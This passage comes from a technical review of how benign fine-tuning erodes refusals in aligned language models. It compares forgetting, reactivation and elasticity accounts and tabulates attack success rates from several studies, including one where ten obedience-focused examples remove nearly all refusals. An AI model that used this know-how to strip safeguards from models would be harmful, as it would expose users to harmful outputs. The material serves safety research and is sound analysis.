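| With 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% / 11.0% / 42.1% | 67.6% / 31.2% / 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% / 4.5% / 32.7% | 57.9% / 9.1% / 60.3% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% / 0.1% / 18.7% | 69.4% / 21.2% / 52.1% |
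| With 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% / 2.5% / 24.5% | 57.6% / 16.7% / 34.2% |

LoRA made by far the largest difference. It also left Llama's MMLU accuracy at 68.2%, so it may protect safety simply by changing the model less. It does not safeguard against harmful data, as Springer and colleagues' Llama results show, and it protected Llama much less after 5,000 benign examples than after 100.

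The ASAM results partly fit the bending theory. In that theory, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path, so flattening that loss should reduce the drift. ASAM helped Qwen a great deal at 100 examples but less at 5,000, and in the original Qwen model the benefit disappeared. In Llama the benefit was smaller from the start, and it didn't shrink in the version with 10,000 extra refusals. However, the comparison doesn't isolate ASAM's effect, because Guo and colleagues used half the usual batch size for ASAM, which doubles the number of steps, and four times the usual learning rate for LoRA.

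Such settings may account for much of the erosion that researchers attribute to benign data. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe responses, as measured by keyword matching, from 16% to about 5% just by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, without making the models less useful. They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training, which smooths the path and keeps the model closer to where it started. In tests on Llama models with Dolly, Alpaca and a third instruction dataset, this worked better than existing methods that require extra safety data.

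All the geometric accounts predict that gentler training will preserve more safety. Halving the learning rate or the number of steps halves t, which cuts the predicted loss of safety to a quarter if the update overlaps with safety-relevant directions from the start, and to a sixteenth if the path has to bend into them. But many experiments use a single setting. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins et al. (2025) note that researchers usually run each experiment once and have generally not explored the effects of learning rate and optimizer. Guo et al. and He et al. both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning.

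Kim and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety often comes from poor optimization choices rather than an inherent trade-off. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which such a trade-off has fundamental limits that depend partly on how similar the datasets are. Such limits could exist even if most published experiments are far from them. Better optimization settings also help less when the fine-tuning data are explicitly harmful, because learning the task then means learning to answer harmful requests.

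## Safety erosion as ordinary catastrophic forgetting

On the forgetting account, refusing harmful requests is an earlier task with no examples in the fine-tuning data, so the model gets worse at it, as any network would. A higher learning rate or a longer training run makes a network lose more of any earlier skill, so the loss of refusals may not need an explanation specific to safety or pretraining. The account doesn't cover what behavior replaces the refusals.

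In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat safety erosion as a problem in continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks in sequence. Safety training is the first task, and training on the user's data is the second. They add that harmful user data involve more than forgetting, because the examples contradict the safety training instead of just leaving it out. The forgetting explanation therefore applies most directly to benign fine-tuning.

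If a developer trains a model on refusals and other tasks together, an update that makes refusals less likely raises the refusal loss, and the next batch of refusals pushes the weights back. Fine-tuning on the user's data alone lacks this correction. Training moves the weights to reduce the loss on that data, and the refusal loss changes as a side effect.

### Distance and curvature in one formula

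Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, define the forgetting of task 1 as the rise in its loss after training on task 2:

F = L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights at the end of each task. If training on task 1 ended at a minimum, the slope of L₁ there is zero, and the second-order expansion leaves only the curvature term. With Δ = w₂ − w₁ and H for the Hessian of L₁,

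F ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½λ‖Δ‖².

Here λ is the largest curvature in any direction, so the two sides are equal only if the weights move along that direction. With λ = 100, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by at most 0.5, and a move of 0.2 raises it by at most 2. With λ = 25, a move of 0.2 raises the loss by at most 0.5.

The proximity account concerns ‖Δ‖ and the fragility account concerns λ, so the bound can't distinguish the forgetting account from either. Only the forgetting account claims that safety is a typical task, and that other tasks taught equally late would have similar values of λ and ‖Δ‖.

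Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the bound is usually loose in high dimensions, because a random change to the weights is mostly not along the steepest directions. Forgetting comes close to the bound only if training on the second task moves the weights along the steepest directions of the first task's loss.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that learned successive versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Some training settings, such as a large learning rate that shrinks over time, lead to flatter minima. Networks trained without these settings forgot 12 times as much of the first task as networks trained with them on both tasks. Using them only for the first task reduced forgetting by about three quarters, and only for the second by about a third.

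Flatness protected refusals much less in Guo and colleagues' Llama model. Extra safety training had cut the model's largest safety curvatures about a hundredfold, but its refusals still collapsed within 25 steps. This doesn't contradict the bound, because an upper limit can fall a hundredfold and still allow enough forgetting to end refusals. The bound also applies to the refusal loss, not the attack success rate (ASR).

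### Testing the standard remedies

If safety erosion is ordinary forgetting, other skills taught late with similar amounts of data should fade about as fast as refusals, and methods that protect earlier tasks in general should protect safety about as well as they protect other skills. The order of training should matter too. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites a two-task experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when safety training came first than when it came last. But nearly every account would predict this, since no later training follows the last task.

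A better test is whether remedies for catastrophic forgetting also preserve safety. Alssum and colleagues aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B using 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, sentiment classification or Python code, either without a continual-learning method or with one of six. The attack success rates (ASRs) are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

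| Method | How it protects the earlier task | ASR, mathematics | ASR, sentiment | ASR, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| DER | Matches the aligned model's stored outputs on safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples, with a small unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
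| LwF | Keeps internal activations on the user's data close to the aligned model's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both tasks after training | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| EWC | Penalizes changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

None of the three datasets contained safety examples, but plain fine-tuning did ten times as much damage with mathematics as with sentiment classification. How much a model forgets therefore depends on more than the absence of safety examples. The mathematics result also differs from that of Cao and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning released models on mathematics mostly preserved their refusals. One possible reason is that safety training with only 10,000 examples is easier to forget than that of a commercially aligned model.

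The success of replay is weak evidence for the forgetting account, because adding refusals to the training data would help whatever the cause of the erosion. A-GEM is more informative, since it never trains on refusals. It compares the gradient of the user's loss, g, with the gradient of the loss on stored safety examples, s. If g·s is negative, a step that lowers the user's loss would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM replaces g with

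g − (g·s / ‖s‖²)s,

which is perpendicular to s. This was enough to keep the ASR below 2%. Most of the erosion in these runs must therefore have come from steps that directly raised the refusal loss when the model took them. A-GEM did worse when 10% of the user's data were harmful, with ASRs of 7% to 17%, as one would expect when the new data contradict the old task.

LwF uses no safety examples, so its low ASRs would be even stronger evidence. However, the paper reports the same three ASRs for LwF with benign data and with 10% harmful data, which may be a copying error. With 20% harmful data, LwF's ASR on the mathematics task rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER.

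### Why weight-protecting penalties do poorly

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the remedy that follows most directly from the bound. It adds a penalty to the user's loss for moving each weight θᵢ away from its aligned value:

(c/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)².

Fᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation left the attack success rate at 44.8% on mathematics. On code, it reduced the share of programming problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%.

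EWC also does badly on ordinary tasks, so its poor result on safety does not contradict the forgetting account. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions ended at 11.2% without protection against forgetting, 13.5% with the best EWC setting that still let the model learn the new task, and 76.9% with replay of 20% of the old questions. Replay therefore works far better than EWC for both safety and an ordinary skill, as the forgetting account predicts.

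The two sets of results differ on gradient projection. A-GEM, one form of it, worked for safety, but the version Zheng and colleagues used left their model at 13.3%. However, their version removed a fixed direction recorded from earlier runs, whereas A-GEM recalculates the direction during training.

EWC scores weights separately, but a sensitive direction is a combination of weights. Suppose the refusal loss is 25(θ₁ + θ₂)². Raising both weights by 0.1 from a minimum increases the loss by 1, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. EWC assigns a curvature of 50 to each weight and, when c = 1, adds a penalty of 0.5 for either change. It therefore penalizes the harmful change too little and also penalizes a harmless one that the user's task might need. Its Fisher entries may also be very small if the aligned model is nearly certain of its refusals.

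*Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) compares five continual-learning methods, including EWC, while varying how much of the network is trainable. It argues that many published rankings hold only for one such setting. EWC's poor results under LoRA may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning.

### Replay across six task orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in a row (writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions), with 5,000 examples of each. Averaged over all six possible task orders, plain fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

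They also tested two forms of replay separately. One trains the model on written refusals. The other, called distillation, trains it to keep its outputs on the same prompts close to what they were before fine-tuning. Both used 500 prompts, 350 harmful and 150 harmless. The table gives averages over three of the orders. Over-refusal is the share of difficult but harmless requests that the model refused.

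| Training | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, ASR | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written refusals | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on written refusals made Mistral far safer than it was originally, so it amounts to new safety training, and its success isn't evidence that it prevented forgetting. It also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. Distillation is a cleaner test because it can only preserve what the model already did. It kept both models close to their starting points on both measures, as the forgetting account predicts. Plain fine-tuning also made Llama stop refusing most of the *harmless* requests it used to refuse, so the model lost a general tendency to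 refuse, not only its refusals of harmful requests.

The order of the tasks had a large effect, but the bound explains only part of it. Under a quadratic loss, a second move in the same direction raises the loss three times as much as an equal first move, so each task should do more damage the later it comes. Science questions fit this pattern, raising Llama's ASR by 4.6 points when they came first and by 12.9 and 21.7 points in the two orders where they came last. Code did not fit, because it raised the ASR by 24.6 points when it came first but lowered it by 2.5 and 14.2 points when it came last.

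The ASR fell even though the training included no safety data, which is hard to reconcile with steadily accumulating damage. Training on code may have lowered the quality of the model's harmful answers, so that the judge model counted fewer of them. The refusals may also have partly come back. Zheng and colleagues saw such rebounds in ordinary skills when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the benchmark these three tasks come from. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during training on another task.

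### Do other late skills fade as fast?

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs allow a direct comparison between safety and other late-taught skills. Under plain fine-tuning, performance on the first two tasks ended an average of at most 2.3 points below its peak, while the ASR rose by 17 points for Mistral and 28 for Llama. The task scores had room to fall further, since training had raised Llama's code score, for example, from 7.3 to about 53. The comparison favors these tasks somewhat, because only one or two tasks followed them while three followed safety training, but that can hardly explain such a gap.

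Forgetting of tasks and loss of safety also vary independently across models. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three aligned models on four tasks in sequence. To avoid training on examples with large gradients, they discarded examples with extreme losses from each batch and trained on the 20% of the batch whose gradients were closest to the median in length. They compared this method with plain training, training on a random 20% of each batch, and several other methods, including EWC.

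| Model | ASR, plain | ASR, random 20% | ASR, EWC | ASR, selected 20% | Task forgetting, plain | Task forgetting, selected 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 17.4% | 10.2% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 40.2% | 18.3% | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 14.1% | 6.0% | 18.5 | 4.3 |

The ASRs are averages over the four stages of training, and task forgetting is the average drop from peak to final accuracy, in points. Under plain training, Llama forgot none of its tasks but had the highest ASR, while Qwen3 forgot by far the most and had the lowest. If a single process caused both task forgetting and the loss of safety, the model that forgot the most should also have lost the most safety. The pattern here is the reverse, although a comparison of three models with different safety training can't settle the question, and the ASRs varied widely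 between stages.

The remedy protected both safety and ordinary tasks in Qwen3. In Llama, it cut the ASR by more than half, but task forgetting rose slightly. Capping the length of every gradient lowered Qwen2.5's ASR only to 31.2%, which suggests that shorter steps alone don't explain the remedy's success, even though the bound on forgetting is lower when ‖Δ‖ is smaller. This is not a strict test of distance, because AdamW rescales gradients, so capping them may barely have shortened the steps.

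Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients often had very short answers, unlike the long answers an aligned model prefers. They attribute the damage to elasticity rather than plain forgetting. Elasticity is the claimed tendency of an aligned model to return toward its pretraining distribution. They also write that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) made Llama less safe, but in their main results the attack success rate fell slightly, from 44.2% to 40.2%. It did rise on a second set of harmful requests, from 27.8% to 31.0%.

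Guo and colleagues ran the most explicit control. They trained their two models on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, or on MUSE-News, which tests knowledge of news articles. They then fine-tuned each model on the 100 Alpaca examples that had removed refusals. The last two rows show the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, before and after training on 10,000 refusals.

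| Skill | Model | Released model | After training on the skill | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 90.9% | 77.4% |
| SciQ accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| MUSE-News score | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| MUSE-News score | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Safety (100% − ASR) | Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8% | 100% | 40.4% |
| Safety (100% − ASR) | Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 100% | 32.5% |

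Llama lost 13.5 points of SciQ accuracy and 59.6 points of safety. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is unusually fragile.

However, SciQ is a poor control because the models could already answer the questions. Llama scored 92.6% before the SciQ training, which if anything lowered its score slightly. Its skill came from pretraining and general instruction tuning, and a skill with that much training behind it may be harder to forget than one learned late. MUSE-News in Qwen is the only control where the extra training added much. The model gained 7.3 points and then lost 1.5, about a fifth of the gain.

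The corresponding loss for safety was far larger. On StrongREJECT, the extra refusals raised the share of harmful requests that got no harmful answer from 44.8% to 90.5%, and the 100 Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%, erasing about 95% of the gain. On a test built from real user conversations, the models lost about 77% of the gain. The objection therefore still holds under the best available control, although it rests on one model's score on one dataset.

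### Comparing ASR with accuracy

Those percentages still don't measure the same thing. Refusing is a yes-or-no choice that depends mostly on how the answer begins, so a modest change in probabilities can flip it. We can call the amount by which the model favors the right answer over the wrong one the request's margin, and assume the model gets the request wrong when the margin falls below zero.

Suppose margins follow a bell curve, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for harmful requests, and an average of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 4 for exam questions. The model then answers 2% of the harmful requests and gets 91% of the exam questions right. If fine-tuning lowers every margin by 3, the ASR rises to 84%, but exam accuracy falls only to 72%. The ASR changes more because the margins for harmful requests are bunched more closely together.

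Such bunching is plausible because many refusals begin with the same words. A change that makes this opening less likely weakens all of those refusals together. Correct exam answers differ from one another, so no single change of this kind makes them all wrong.

This shows only that a gap between ASR and accuracy can be an artifact. A fair test would compare margins directly. Guo and colleagues calculated such a margin for refusals, as the difference between the scores of typical refusing and complying first words. It changed from positive to negative after benign fine-tuning, but they report no equivalent margin for SciQ. A formulaic habit unrelated to safety, such as opening every answer with a fixed phrase, would also be a good control if it were taught with as many examples as the refusals.

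### Lost behavior and lost knowledge

The biography experiment comes closest to such a control. After 62,500 steps of training on the original questions, accuracy on them was nearly 100%, but it fell to about 10% in the first 150 steps of training on new people. Ordinary skills, and not only safety behavior, can therefore collapse suddenly after long training.

The collapse also overstated how much the model had forgotten. To check whether it had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps of the new task, and to 96% for the model from the end of it. The retraining data contained no information about the people in the test, so the model must have kept the facts and only stopped using them in its answers. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious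 forgetting.

They argue that the same thing happens to refusals. Fine-tuning on ten examples that put obedience first raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 99.8%, and fine-tuning on ten refusals then lowered it to 0.8%. This is weaker evidence than the biography test, because ten refusals might teach any compliant model to refuse. The experiment lacks a control in which a model that never had safety training is fine-tuned on the same ten refusals. Freezing the bottom six layers during the obedience training kept the ASR at 1.2%. This shows that the damage depended on changes to those layers, but it doesn't show how much of its safety training the damaged model retained.

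Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a network can lose access to many old facts without erasing them. In their simplified model, the network looks up each fact with a key, a vector k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e. The part μ is common to all facts and e is specific to one. Two different keys therefore overlap by about α, and learning new facts moves the internal state of every old fact by about

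−α × (average error on the new facts).

If the new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, the errors point the same way and their average is large. All the old facts quickly shift together toward the new answers, and those with answers elsewhere become unreadable, although their positions relative to one another hardly change. With 1,000 new facts and α = 0.5, the shared shift has a weight of 0.5, while each new fact's own error has a weight of only about 0.001 in its own learning. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with them, and further training on the new facts alone partly reverses it. Individual old facts also erode throughout training, more slowly but permanently.

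Palit and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in larger networks. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse in a language model trained on invented biographies, and removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model.

They studied facts rather than refusals, but the conditions for a collapse resemble those of benign fine-tuning, where harmful requests share features with ordinary ones and nearly all the new answers begin by complying. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest a fast process and a slow one. In their Llama models, 100 Alpaca examples produced most or all of the rise in attack success rate, while MMLU accuracy kept falling as the number of examples grew to 5,000. They describe only the later decline in accuracy as consistent with catastrophic forgetting.

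If refusals disappear through a shared shift, the variety of the new answers should matter as much as their number. In Palit and colleagues' model, forgetting was only gradual when the new answers were spread across the whole vocabulary. By analogy, benign data that includes some refusals of harmless requests should erode safety more slowly than data that contains only compliant answers.

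## Reactivation of a suppressed pretrained mode

The reactivation account tries to explain why a fine-tuned model gives competent harmful answers. Forgetting can explain why the model stops refusing, but not why it answers competently. Pretraining text includes insults, instructions for crimes and people complying with requests of every kind, so on this account a few fine-tuning examples only have to select a way of responding that the model already has.

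Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, divide a model's answers in a way that makes this idea exact. For a harmful request x, let r be the total probability of a refusal, R the distribution of the model's refusals, and C the distribution of its compliant answers. The probability of an answer y is then

p(y | x) = r · R(y | x) + (1 − r) · C(y | x).

Suppose an aligned model refuses with probability r = 0.999. If fine-tuning lowers r to 0.1 for harmful requests in general and leaves C unchanged, every compliant answer becomes 900 times as likely, including answers on topics the training examples never mentioned.

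Any model's answers fit this formula, so the fit is not evidence for the account. The weak claim is that alignment greatly increased r but left C largely unchanged from the base model, so the old way of responding is still available. The strong claim is that further training pulls the model back toward its pretraining distribution, even if the new data don't push it that way. The proximity, fragility and forgetting explanations are all compatible with the weak claim. The strong claim proposes an additional cause and predicts that a model whose safety behavior has eroded will come to resemble its base model.

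### Toxic language after preference training

The most detailed study of the weak claim concerns toxic language rather than harmful instructions. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium, a small and old language model, that make it swear and insult people. Each of its 24 layers has 4,096 neurons in its feed-forward part, and each neuron has two vectors. The key vector kᵢ determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector vᵢ is what it then adds to the model's internal state x:

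x ← x + Σ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ.

The function σ keeps a neuron's contribution close to zero when x·kᵢ is well below zero. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, to recognize toxic comments. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. When active, many of these vectors make swear words and insults more likely.

Next, they trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely relative to rejected ones. The preferred texts were ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the rejected ones were toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

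DPO had barely changed the toxic value vectors. Small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted the internal state away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so those neurons became less active. To undo this, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

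DPO therefore left the toxic vectors functional, but it is less certain that DPO works mainly by bypassing them. Amplifying seven toxic neurons tenfold might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic, so the return to almost exactly the old score could be partly a coincidence.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the bypass explanation in four models. They took each pretrained model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked by quieting those neurons, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. It achieved only 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

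Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them moved away from the toxic direction, which outweighed the movement of the rest toward it. The value vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their pre-DPO versions, which fits the weak claim. But the larger models have no small set of suppressed neurons that fine-tuning could switch back on. Toxic language is also only a partial analogy for harmful compliance, since GPT-2 is not a chat model and DPO did not teach it to refuse anything.

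### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used tasks simple enough that they knew exactly what pretraining had taught. In one experiment, a small model learned to count particular letters in a string, mostly the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always had one more b than a. The model could do this by counting the a's and adding one, and the researchers' tests suggest that it did. The fine-tuned model seemed to have lost the ability to report the number of a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons brought that ability back.

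A wrapper is a small transformation added on top of a pretrained ability that is still intact. If refusal training produces a wrapper, the model keeps its ability to give harmful answers. Wrappers were most evident at low learning rates. At a higher rate, the count from the original task was harder to read from the model's internal state, so fine-tuning can also damage the pretrained ability.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether a hidden behavior returns faster than a new one can be learned. They pretrained small language models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they trained a model whose pretraining contained no twists. One of their three methods for removing twists reduced the share of stories with a twist to the control's starting level, which allows a fair comparison.

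| Model | Stories with a twist before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once been able to write twists relearned faster, and the control caught up only at the end. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories, and a difference of nine stories to five could be chance. The training loss is stronger evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

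In all these revivals, the new training data required the old behavior, so the revivals resemble fine-tuning on harmful examples more than on benign ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a superficially unrelated task could also remove a safety wrapper by accident, but the twist experiment doesn't test this.

Researchers in the two lines of work disagree about how suppression changes a model internally. Jain and colleagues found small, localized wrappers, often in the later layers, whereas DPO spread its changes across the whole network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the penalty in preference training, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

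### Base-model activations in an aligned model

*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) studied full-sized chat models. The researchers gave the same harmful request to a base model and its aligned version, replaced the aligned model's internal activations at one layer with the base model's, and let the aligned model's remaining layers produce the answer. Those layers had never been trained on such a mixture, so they might have restored the refusal or produced nonsense.

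The aligned models behaved more and more like their base models as the replacement moved to deeper layers. The refusal rate was halfway between the aligned and base levels at about 31% of the network's depth in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 35% in OLMo-2-13B, 58% in Qwen2.5-14B, 75% in Qwen2.5-7B and 88% in Tülu-3-8B. Random noise of the same size left refusals intact in the three models tested, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. The evidence from Llama-2-7B is less convincing because about half of its answers became repetitive or meaningless beyond 30% depth.

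A model with replaced activations is equivalent to a hybrid of the base model's lower layers and the aligned model's upper layers. When the switch happens at 88% of the depth, only an eighth of the layers are aligned, so the hybrid unsurprisingly behaves much like the base model. The result for Mistral-7B is more striking because more than two-thirds of the hybrid's layers came from the aligned model.

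Sharma and Trivedi warn that this doesn't show where a behavior is stored. Alignment may have made its important changes in the layers below the switch, or the layers above it may be unable to override the representations they receive. They also found that the base model can supply the content of the answer. In a related experiment, they tested models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge on multiple-choice questions. When the original model saw the answer options in a different order, the hybrid chose the letter that was correct for that order. An aligned model's upper layers can evidently still use its base model's representations, but this doesn't show that its own lower layers can still produce them.

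The training method also matters. When Sharma and Trivedi trained base models to refuse, LoRA versions of Llama-3.1-8B reverted 10 to 19 layers earlier than fully fine-tuned versions. Two of the five fully fine-tuned versions never reverted, nor did any of the five fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Alignment can therefore change a model's later layers enough to preserve refusal, though it often doesn't.

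### Elasticity

The weak claim explains where competent harmful answers come from and why ten harmful examples can affect requests on other topics. It doesn't explain why benign fine-tuning should favor compliance over refusal. The base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma could already continue a refusal once it had begun, so refusing is also a pretrained way of responding. One simple explanation is that benign datasets consist almost entirely of compliant answers. Another, from the strong claim, is that the model's pretraining itself pulls it back.

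Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. Rebound means that the more thoroughly developers align a model, the faster it returns toward that distribution when trained in the opposite direction.

Their theory treats training as data compression. A model that gives a text x the probability p(x) can encode it in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so a text with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. A lower training loss therefore means shorter codes. Ji and colleagues treat the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and the fine-tuning data D₃ as one collection that an ideal compressor of limited size encodes together. It fits the mixture

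p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|),

in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size.

They then calculate what happens when D₃ grows slightly. They interpret their theorem to mean that the compressor gets worse at encoding both earlier datasets, at a rate inversely proportional to each dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, compression of the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiffer one, which represents pretraining, hardly stretches.

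### What the theorem leaves out

The ideal compressor has access to all three datasets at once, so their order makes no difference. Order matters in real fine-tuning because the model trains only on D₃, and the earlier datasets affect the result only through the weights they left behind. Adding ten examples to a collection of billions would barely change the mixture, whereas fine-tuning on ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals. The theorem compares two rates of change but doesn't predict that either change will be large.

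Gradient descent also has no built-in pull toward the pretraining distribution. If the fine-tuning data were answers sampled from the aligned model itself, the average gradient of the loss would be zero, so training would not push the weights in any direction on average, however large the pretraining dataset had been. Pretraining can still influence which changes are easy to make, but this depends on the shape of the loss landscape, which the theorem doesn't describe.

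The theorem also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define a normalized rate as a constant minus the compression rate, where a lower compression rate means shorter codes. A higher normalized rate should therefore mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse. For example, suppose there are four possible answers, and each of three datasets gives a different one a probability of 70% and the other three 10% each. D₁ has 1,000 examples and D₂ has 10. Adding one example's worth of D₃ makes the average code for D₁ about 0.00001 bits longer, but it makes the code for D₂ about 0.0007 bits shorter, because it reduces D₁'s share of the data. The smaller dataset changes far more, as the theorem states, but here its compression improves.

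Ji and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that their proof assumes the probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are far more common than the rest. They say researchers still need to study the real distributions.

### Is training back easier than training forward?

The experiments could still show elasticity even if the theorem doesn't establish it. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned base models on them in turn, and saved a checkpoint after each. They had each checkpoint answer new prompts. Then they trained the first checkpoint on the second's answers (forward) and the second on the first's answers (back), and compared the training losses.

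| Base model | Alpaca, back | Alpaca, forward | Safety data, back | Safety data, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.1589 | 0.2018 | 0.2730 | 0.2809 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.1772 | 0.1958 | 0.2419 | 0.2439 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2540 | 0.2573 | 0.2097 | 0.2156 |

With other pairs of checkpoints and a third dataset, the loss was lower going back in all 27 such comparisons. On safety data, however, the gap was below 3% in six of nine comparisons. It was 16% and 17% in the two that involved Llama3-8B's last checkpoint.

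Even a consistent gap doesn't show that going back is easier, because the two directions use different target answers. The expected loss on a set of answers is

loss = entropy of the answers + KL(answers ‖ model).

Entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are, and only the KL term measures how far the model is from them. Suppose the first checkpoint's answers have an entropy of 0.15 and the second's have an entropy of 0.19. With a KL divergence of 0.01 in both directions, the loss would be 0.16 going back to the first checkpoint and 0.20 going forward to the second, even though the distance is the same. Subtracting the entropy from each loss would make the comparison fairer.

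### Why more aligned models fall faster

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The examples were positive and negative film reviews in one version and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off. The researchers attribute the steep part to rebound and the flat part to resistance, because by then the model is close to its pretraining distribution.

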